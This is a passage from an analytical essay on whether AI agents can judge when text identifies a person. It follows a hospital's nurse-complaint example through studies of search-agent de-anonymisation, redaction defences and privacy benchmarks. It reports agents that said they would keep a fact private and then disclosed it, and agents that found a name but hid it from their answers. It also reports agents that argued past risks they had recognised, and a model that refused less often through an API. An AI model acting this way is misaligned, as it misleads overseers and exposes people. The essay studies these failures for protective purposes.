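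Training on the originals is a serious flaw. If a model has already read a document with the names in it, its success is no evidence of how it would do on a letter that no model has seen. The celebrity test has a similar problem, because very few people are as well documented as film stars.

The objection to the Swiss study is weaker, at least on identifiability. Ochs and Habernal point out that no redaction tool can hide what newspapers have already printed, which is a fair defence of the tool. But if readers can match the ruling to a news story, the ruling still identifies the person, and it may contain embarrassing details that the story left out. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it took into account that a public list of research projects could help readers identify the person in the anti-fraud office's press release.

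The newer experiments avoid these problems to different degrees. The conference reviews do so best, since no model can have memorised who wrote reviews that were never public. The models had probably read other work by the same people, but any model used in a real attack would have too. The Hacker News results are more doubtful, because the models may have seen the original profiles in training, with the LinkedIn addresses still in them. Wen and Li wrote new interviews and blocked search results from the Reddit forum where they had found their subjects, but they couldn't remove what the models had already learned from that forum. Models identified 15–28% of the subjects without searching, and some of those identifications may therefore come from posts in which the subjects introduced themselves.

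Ochs and Habernal conclude that only truly private data can show how well redaction works, and that public researchers can rarely get it. The conference reviews suggest that someone who already holds private data could instead run the test and publish only the totals. A hospital could do this with old complaints, but its staff have usually published far less than machine learning researchers, so the results could be very different.

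### Anonymising text against agents

If a model understands what makes a text identifying, it should be able to remove it. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their interviews, choosing only interviews that at least one set-up had identified. Twelve set-ups then attacked each version:

| Defence | Identified on average | Identified by the best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 97% |
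| Presidio masks names, places and similar details | 62% | 85% |
| The same, then a model paraphrases the text | 46% | 66% |
| Passages flagged by a model trained on earlier attacks are removed | 35% | 56% |
| A model replaces true details with false ones | 34% | 57% |
| The text stays the same, but the attacker is told to protect privacy | 22% | 58% |

Masking names did little to prevent identification because the most revealing parts were often ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job next to a project and a time period. False details worked better, but a hospital that wants to report a real complaint can't use them. Some attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, attributed this to transcription errors and named the right person anyway.

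Paraphrasing can hide an author's style, but not what they know. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite texts to disguise the writer. For volunteers' private peer reviews, this cut two models' success rate at identifying the writer from about 41% to about 15%. It hardly helped for research papers, where the share for which Opus 5.5 named an author fell only from 35% to 31%.

The instruction to protect privacy had the lowest average, but it made the models look safer than they were. Some models ignored it, and others found the name but left it out of their answers. Among the answers that withheld a name, 37% came from agents that had retrieved it while searching, and 58% still described the person in detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a name, but it had found the right one in 62% of cases, which a check of its answers alone would not have shown.

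### Does finding people mean judging well?

A model that can find people might also be able to judge whether information identifies someone. Before publishing the summary, the hospital could give it to a second agent, ask who wrote the letter, and publish only if the agent fails to identify the writer.

A success would be strong evidence against publishing. If an ordinary agent can find the nurse for a few dollars, so can any reader with the same tools, and the law would very probably count that as a means reasonably likely to be used. The hospital can also check the answer, because it has her name on the original letter. (It would have to keep the letter from the second agent, or the test would be worthless.)

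A failed attempt to identify someone would show much less than a successful one. In Wen and Li's experiment, the best set-up failed on about 425 of the 822 interviews, and at least one other set-up identified the subject in about a quarter of those. A hospital that tried only the best set-up would have passed all of the roughly 425 interviews as anonymous. A model may also fail because it refuses the request. Lermen and colleagues got no name for 22 of their 33 scientists, and they count refusals and honest abstentions together.

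A search that fails now can also succeed later. The match Li rejected seems to have involved a project whose paper was still under review, and Li expects the scientist to be easier to identify once the paper is published.

Most importantly for the nurse, all these agents search as strangers, so the experiments are least informative about her colleagues, the readers most likely to identify her.

Trying to identify someone also intrudes on them. To test the summary, the second agent would send details of the complaint to a search engine, and it might open the nurse's baby photographs and learn things about her family that the hospital has no reason to know. It might also accuse the wrong person, such as a nurse who never complained. When Wen and Li's agents had the right name in their search results but settled on a different answer, 82% of those answers named another specific person.

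The agent should therefore search only if the result could change its decision. Here it couldn't, because people on the ward will recognise the nurse whatever the search finds. An agent that realises this judges identifiability better than one that spends an hour looking for her online.

#### Learning from other models' attacks

An agent that doesn't search has to predict what a search would find, and there is some evidence that models can learn to do this. Wen and Li built the defence that removed flagged passages by having a model study what earlier attackers had searched for and found, and mark the passages that revealed each person's identity. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to find such passages from the interview alone.

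Training mainly taught Qwen to stop flagging harmless text. The share of its flagged text that overlapped with the passages marked by the larger model rose from 20% to 77%. The share of the marked text that it found rose less, from 40% to 52%, so it still missed nearly half.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to teaching a model to judge identifiability. The small model had to flag what would help an attacker, without carrying out an attack itself. But Wen and Li trained and tested it on interviews that one model wrote around the same eight main questions, so it may do worse on other text, such as a complaint letter. It also learned from attackers with web search, so its training didn't teach it to flag details that only a colleague would recognise.

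#### Knowing whom it knows

Desai and colleagues found another sign that models can predict the result of an attack. They gave a model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate from 0 to 3 how familiar it was with that person. They compared these ratings with how often the model recognised the person's writing. Fable 5.2 identified none of the conference reviewers it had rated 0, and correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by those it had rated 3.

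On Reddit, Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings were a better predictor than posting frequency of which accounts it identified. In a random pair of accounts, one that it identified and one that it didn't, it had rated the identified account as more familiar 89% of the time. Posting frequency ranks the two correctly only 78% of the time.

This is some evidence of self-knowledge, because the model usefully predicted its own ability without seeing the text. But part of that success probably comes from knowing who is well known, since one model's ratings also predicted how well other models would do. Fame can't be the whole explanation, at least if posting activity is a fair measure of it, because among accounts that posted about equally often, Opus 5.5 still did much better on the ones it called familiar.

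A low familiarity rating doesn't guarantee anonymity either. With little time to reason, Fable 5.2 recognised 8% of comments from accounts it was slightly familiar with, and with the most time it recognised 38%. An agent that rates its familiarity quickly could underestimate what a model with more time to reason can recognise.

The hospital's agent could use this method because it has the nurse's name. It would probably rate her 0 and conclude, correctly, that a model couldn't recognise her from her writing. But it would be wrong to conclude that the summary was anonymous, because the rating doesn't predict whether people on the ward could recognise her.

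The models' confidence has a similar limit. When Fable 5.2 was at least 25% confident about who wrote a public text, it was right 87% of the time. This helps an attacker decide which answers to trust, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to publish, because low confidence may only mean that this model didn't find the right clue on this attempt.

None of these experiments appears to have measured the judgement directly. Researchers could measure it by asking a model, before any search, whether a particular kind of reader could identify the person, and then having such a reader try. Wen and Li's interviews would work well for a test with readers who search the web. A test with colleagues would require a workplace whose staff agreed to take part.

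### Why the standard keeps moving

Because the EU test depends partly on cost and technology, its result can change as technology improves. The EDPB's draft guidelines say that agentic AI reduces the time and cost of identifying people. The experiments support this. In one, Paleka and colleagues' agents matched professional investigators at a fraction of the cost.

Models are also improving quickly. On the 143 interviews that Wen and Li used to test defences, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the subjects, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%. Part of that gap may be due to size, because GPT-4.1 Mini was small even for its time. On the recent Reddit comments, the success rate rose from 17% with Opus 5.5 to 31% with Fable 5.2 in less than two months.

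A model's estimate of what an outsider could realistically find out is based on court cases, guidance and studies written before its training ended. Many of these come from a time when connecting scattered facts about a private person took days of skilled work, and it was often reasonable to assume that nobody would bother. Searching has since become easier, so a model that still makes this assumption will mostly err by classifying identifiable texts as anonymous.

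Telling the agent what current search agents can do should help, but only for a while. A published summary stays online, so the agent also has to allow for tools that don't exist yet.

AI companies could make identification harder again by having their models refuse to do it, but an agent shouldn't count on refusals to protect anyone, because a reader who gets a refusal in one place can try another or download an open-weight model. When Desai and colleagues used Fable 5.2 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments. It gave no answer for only 14 when they sent the same comments through the developer API.

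Easier searching makes little difference to the nurse's colleagues, who could always recognise her. It matters more for the stranger in another country, who can now ask an agent to look for the nurse's baby photographs instead of searching by hand.

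## Whether agents apply the test while doing other work

When researchers test whether models can notice clues, estimate group sizes or find people, they tell the model to do so. An agent in the middle of another task, like the hospital's, first has to realise that there is something to check.

An agent that doesn't apply the test while doing other work can publish text that lets readers identify someone, as with the nurse's summary, or identify someone itself when nobody asked it to.

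### Naming people nobody asked about

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem, which they call inference-driven linkage, in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. Here, an agent works out who a record is about by combining details that don't identify anyone on their own with information from another source.

Suppose a shop wants to know whether customers who write reviews spend more. It gives an agent a table of purchases with customer numbers and a log of anonymous reviewers' activity. The agent could answer with averages, but it might also notice that one reviewer and one customer buy the same kinds of product and have the same unusual number of refunds, and report that they are the same person.

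The researchers created 60 pairs of tables like these, with invented data. Each table described ten people, and exactly one person was in both. The two tables shared five columns, three with common values and two with rarer ones. Some pairs shared facts about people's habits, some shared times and places, such as when someone entered a restricted area, and some mixed the two. Each model received every pair with three different requests. The table shows how often it identified the person who was in both:

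| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| Ordinary analysis, with an instruction not to link records | 5% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 could usually make the link but rarely did so unless asked, while Claude 4.5 made it in about three quarters of the ordinary analyses. No model refused an ordinary analysis, so GPT-5's rate may be low simply because it answered with averages, not because it considered anyone's privacy.

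The tasks also pushed models towards linking. The researchers kept only tasks that required both tables, and since just one person was in both, there was little to learn from combining them except about that person. Still, GPT-5 scored 0.87 out of 1 for completing the ordinary analyses, so linking can't have been necessary very often. (The score measured whether a model completed the task, not how good its analysis was.)

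The instruction in the last row worked well and lowered scores for ordinary analysis by only 0.05 to 0.10. It lowered scores more when the user asked for a particular customer. Claude 4.5's score fell from 0.99 to 0.45, partly because the instruction was to refuse such requests. GPT-5 stopped linking and still scored 0.82.

But the agent didn't have to work out the hardest part, because the instruction warned that one dataset would contain real identities and the other would be anonymous, and explained how matching them could expose someone. A manager who thinks that deleting a name makes a letter anonymous wouldn't write such an instruction. The rates also cover only what the agent said. Wen and Li found that agents told to protect privacy often still retrieved the name but left it out of the answer.

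In the rest of the study, Ko and colleagues told agents to identify people. The researchers chose 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, all of which repeatedly mentioned places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web search named ten people whom the researchers could match to public evidence. Evidently, someone could have found other users besides Thelma Arnold, although these histories were much easier to trace than most.

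### Contextual integrity

Many more tests examine whether agents share information appropriately. Most of them rely on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways its setting allows, rather than as secrecy. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that define a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

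The nurse sent the hospital a complaint about her own treatment so that someone would investigate it. If the hospital publishes the same words on its website, the flow of information may be wrong because the recipients and the terms are different.

ConfAIde (2023) was the first test of language models based on this theory, and it examined how well models reason about what to disclose. PrivacyLens (2024) added agents, and tested both how models answer questions about a situation and how they then act in it. PrivaCI-Bench (2025) draws on regulations and real court cases, but most of its questions are about whether a flow of information complies with the rules.

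Newer tests give agents whole tasks. In CI-Work, an agent has to write to someone at work, and its search through emails, chats and meeting notes turns up both facts the recipient needs and facts they shouldn't see. Of the agents tested on its 125 tasks, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of disclosing at least one fact the recipient shouldn't see, at 15.8%, and Grok-3 had the highest, at 50.9%. But DeepSeek-R1 didn't show good judgement, because it also passed on only 53% of what recipients needed, compared with 95% for Grok-3.

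Users can unintentionally make improper disclosures more likely. GPT-5 disclosed something it shouldn't have in 28% of tasks. That share rose when the user stressed that the work was important and had to be thorough, and nearly doubled when the user also listed sources to draw on. The hospital's manager would apply the same pressure by asking for enough detail to show that the hospital takes complaints seriously.

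These models are now fairly old, but newer ones also leak. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, had the lowest rate, leaking protected information in 32.5% of tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked it in 94.4%. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points.

Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers worded the tasks to make leaks more likely. They never asked for private information, but they might ask for a briefing that readers could understand on its own, which encourages an agent to add background. A request for a summary for a hospital's website is similar. Readers who know nothing about the case need some context, and the easiest detail to add is that the writer is a paediatric nurse just back from leave.

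The type of information the agents leaked is more relevant to identifiability than how often they leaked it. They were much better at protecting information that looks private. On average, they leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and Social Security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. A colleague might recognise someone by a booking or a preference, even though either may be harmless alone.

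Agents also have trouble leaving out material that appears next to what they need. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had leak rates of 12.5% or less when it had to consider the recipient or the scope of the task, but 33.3% when forbidden content was on the screen beside the content it needed. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included confidential personnel information about three employees in a routine update for a colleague.

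### Recognising a problem and going ahead anyway

One might expect an agent that understands a privacy rule to follow it. Several studies show that it often doesn't.

*MPCI-Bench* (2026) compares models' answers about whether sharing something would be appropriate with what they do when they have tools. Qwen3-VL-30B answered such questions well, but still shared images in over 90% of the cases where it shouldn't have. GPT-5 did so in 57%. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's internal activity indicated whether sharing was appropriate, yet the model disclosed private information in 42.5% of test scenarios.

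Agents sometimes write that they will keep information private and then reveal it. *AgentTell* (2026) tests agents that browse websites after learning a private fact about the user. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote that it would not share the fact, but in 784 of these (57%) it did. One Claude agent wrote that it was moving on without telling a new site which subscription the user had. It then opened the site's guide for customers on the Plus plan, which revealed the user's subscription.

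That agent seems to have thought of sharing as typing the fact into a box. The hospital's agent could make the same mistake by assuming that removing names prevents identification. It could sincerely note that it must protect the nurse's identity, then delete her name and staff number and publish the rest.

The clearest examples come from *Trilemma* (2026), which tests agents that have to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing their work. The researchers read the reasoning behind 38 disclosures by open-weight models. The agents had usually identified the risk correctly in general terms. In six cases the agent then checked the specific sentence it was about to post, and in five of those it posted the sentence anyway. Some agents reasoned that the reader would only be guessing (one wrote, "Bob can do the arithmetic"), and others that the audience already knew or that honesty came first.

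All three excuses would work for the nurse's summary. Her colleagues would have to put two facts together, they already know about her leave, and a more detailed summary is a more honest one. But a reader who can do the arithmetic is exactly what makes a text identifying. (The researchers chose cases in which the agent had disclosed something, so these examples explain how disclosures happen but not how often.)

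### Appropriate is not the same as anonymous

These tests mostly score whether sharing is appropriate, not whether information identifies anyone. In many tasks, the agent and the recipient both know whom the information is about. A recruiter's agent, for example, only has to decide whether a manager should see an applicant's background check. An agent could get every such case right and still publish the nurse's summary if it believed the summary no longer identified anyone.

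The gap between what models recognise and what they do is therefore only indirect evidence about identifiability. Agents probably do no better at recognising identifiability, because noticing that a job and a period of leave point to one person takes more thought than noticing a medical record, but a study of background checks can't establish this.

A more direct test would give an agent an ordinary publishing task, like the manager's, and record whether it mentioned the risk that someone could be identified or changed the text because of that risk. The researchers would then show the same model the same text and ask whether the text could identify anyone. The difference between the two results would measure how much of its ability to judge this the model uses without being asked.

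Decisions by courts and regulators could supply some of the right answers. PrivaCI-Bench shows that real cases can be turned into test questions, and in cases such as the one about the anti-fraud office's press release, the central question was whether the information identified a person. The best-known cases are probably in a model's training data, so it might reproduce the outcome instead of working it out. To reduce this risk, the people writing the test could change the facts, for example by removing the researcher's country and her father's job from the press release, and ask lawyers whether the answer would change. The test would also need cases in which the information was anonymous, or a model could score perfectly by always answering "yes".

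### Ways to support the judgement

If agents often fail to raise the question, an organisation can add a check that doesn't depend on them. The options below differ in which errors they prevent and how much they rely on the agent noticing a problem first.

#### A fixed rule for risky combinations

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's computer and checks every message before it goes to an AI company. The program replaces names, addresses and other listed details with realistic false ones, then restores the real ones in the reply. It also warns the user when a message contains any of ten risky combinations of details, a list based partly on Sweeney's work.

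A rule like this is fast and predictable, and it runs whether or not the agent has thought about privacy. It reduces missed identifications of the kinds on its list. But seven of the ten combinations include a name, phone number, email address or internet address. Only three can flag a text without any of these, and they depend on dates of birth, postcodes, sex, locations and employers. The rule would not flag the nurse's summary, which gives her job and her recent leave.

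Jathanna gives the similar example of someone who writes that they are the only radiologist at a named regional hospital, and acknowledges that no finite set of rules can cover such cases. The system's F1 of 98.87% measures detection of the listed types of detail, and Jathanna did not score combinations of details separately.

The rule also causes false alarms. It gives its highest warning for any two of ZIP code, date of birth and sex. In one test message, a 34-year-old woman gives her ZIP code and asks about health insurance. Her sex and ZIP code are enough to set off the warning, though thousands of women may live there.

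#### A written codebook

A language model can follow written instructions that leave more room for judgement. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) turns the UK's test into a codebook of definitions, examples and exceptions. The model has to imagine an intruder with access to public sources and flag any combination of details that fits fewer than five people. For example, a student who wrote a thesis on privacy technology at a named university counts as identifiable, but a parent who lives in Berlin doesn't.

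The model then rewrites the text, changing as little as it can. It first removes private details that don't matter to the request, then replaces or generalises others, and blanks details out only as a last resort. Finally, it checks whether the remaining details could together identify someone.

Grötzner and Tippe tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 127 chatbot requests, some of them invented. In 25 of the requests, a combination of details could identify someone. The codebook method dealt with about 87% of these, compared with 16% for Presidio. The paper's headline figure of 90% is for trade secrets. Gemini helped judge its own results, but a human expert also checked every request.

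This is good evidence that written guidance can reduce missed identifications, at least with a capable model. The small models the researchers tried couldn't do the task well enough. Gemini was tested on only 25 requests, and the method failed on some of the hardest. One came from a doctoral student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and described their publications. Gemini estimated that at least five people fit the description and left the details in. The human experts couldn't agree on whether only one person fit it or more than five did.

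Rewriting the requests removed useful detail. In 18% of all cases, the chatbot's answer to the rewritten request had lost something critical. This happened even in 16% of the 75 ordinary requests, which contained no personal data. In another case, the model changed the name of a piece of software to protect a company's secrets but left in the error code, which meant nothing without the name. An agent that summarised complaints this way might report a fault in "a medical device" when it needed to warn people about a particular one.

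The codebook would probably flag the nurse's summary as identifying, since only about three people fit it. It would be less likely to flag a vaguer summary that only a colleague could trace to her, because the imagined intruder knows only what is public.

#### Treating doubtful data as personal

An organisation can also tell its agents to treat information as personal whenever they are unsure. This reduces missed identifications, but only when the agent has doubts, so it doesn't help if an agent believes it has made the nurse's letter anonymous by deleting her name.

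How much harm the extra false alarms do depends on what the agent does next. The hospital can still use personal data to investigate the complaint. An agent that responds to doubt by sending the summary to fewer people does much less damage than one that deletes its substance or refuses the task.

Telling an agent to be cautious can also make it withhold information the task requires. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, the share of tasks with a wrong disclosure fell from 28% to 21%, but the share of necessary facts it passed on also fell, from 93% to 81%. When they instead told it to consider the sender's and recipient's roles, wrong disclosures fell about as much, and it passed on slightly more of the necessary facts (85%).

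*GapLeak* (2026), which tests agents that fill in forms on manipulated websites, found a larger effect. Two sets of instructions cut excessive disclosure from 35% to about 10%, while task success fell from 50% to 32%. Some models also avoided disclosing a missing detail by inventing a plausible one. This protects the user's privacy, but in a complaint summary, inventing a detail would be worse than leaving it out.

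A strict version of this rule would harm research. Doctors learn about rare diseases from reports on very few patients, and almost every such report raises some doubt about whether a patient could be identified. An agent that blurred the age, symptoms and order of events might remove what another doctor needs to recognise the disease. Some research also requires linking records. An agent following Ko and colleagues' instruction not to match datasets would have refused to help with Sweeney's Washington study, which showed that the state was selling identifiable hospital records.

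Journalists have a different problem, because they often mean to identify someone. If a reporter asks for a summary of a minister's expense claims, the summary should make clear whose claims they are. An agent that removed the minister's name because the information is personal would be making a mistake. An agent can also weaken a story by removing details that don't identify anyone. If a building has 600 residents, changing its name to "a large building" in a report that residents complained about the lifts protects nobody, and the building's owner can then ignore the report.

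#### Asking a person

Referring a doubtful case to someone who knows the workplace could reduce both errors. That person may know things an agent can't work out from the letter, for example that three other nurses came back from leave the same week, or that everyone on the ward has already heard about the complaint.

But people aren't reliable reviewers either. In *QuasiLeak-Bench*, human reviewers rarely spotted revealing combinations of clues without help, and Grötzner and Tippe's experts disagreed about the doctoral student even after studying the case closely. If an agent refers too many texts that don't identify anyone, its reviewers will probably start to approve texts without much thought and may miss some that do.

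Whom the agent asks also matters, because the question itself could reveal that the nurse complained. Her ward manager knows best who would recognise her, but the letter criticises how the ward treated her. The officer who investigates complaints is a better choice, because that officer already has the letter. The agent could also suggest asking the nurse herself. She can say who knows about her leave, and she may not want any summary published.

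Referral shouldn't depend only on the agent's sense of risk, since agents in *Trilemma* recognised risks and then persuaded themselves to disregard them. The hospital could instead require a referral whenever an agent is about to publish something based on one person's letter. The rule is crude and would send some harmless summaries for review, but the agent can apply it without judging identifiability. The agent would then give the officer the details it had kept, "paediatric nurse" and "recently back from parental leave", and ask who at the hospital would recognise the person from them.
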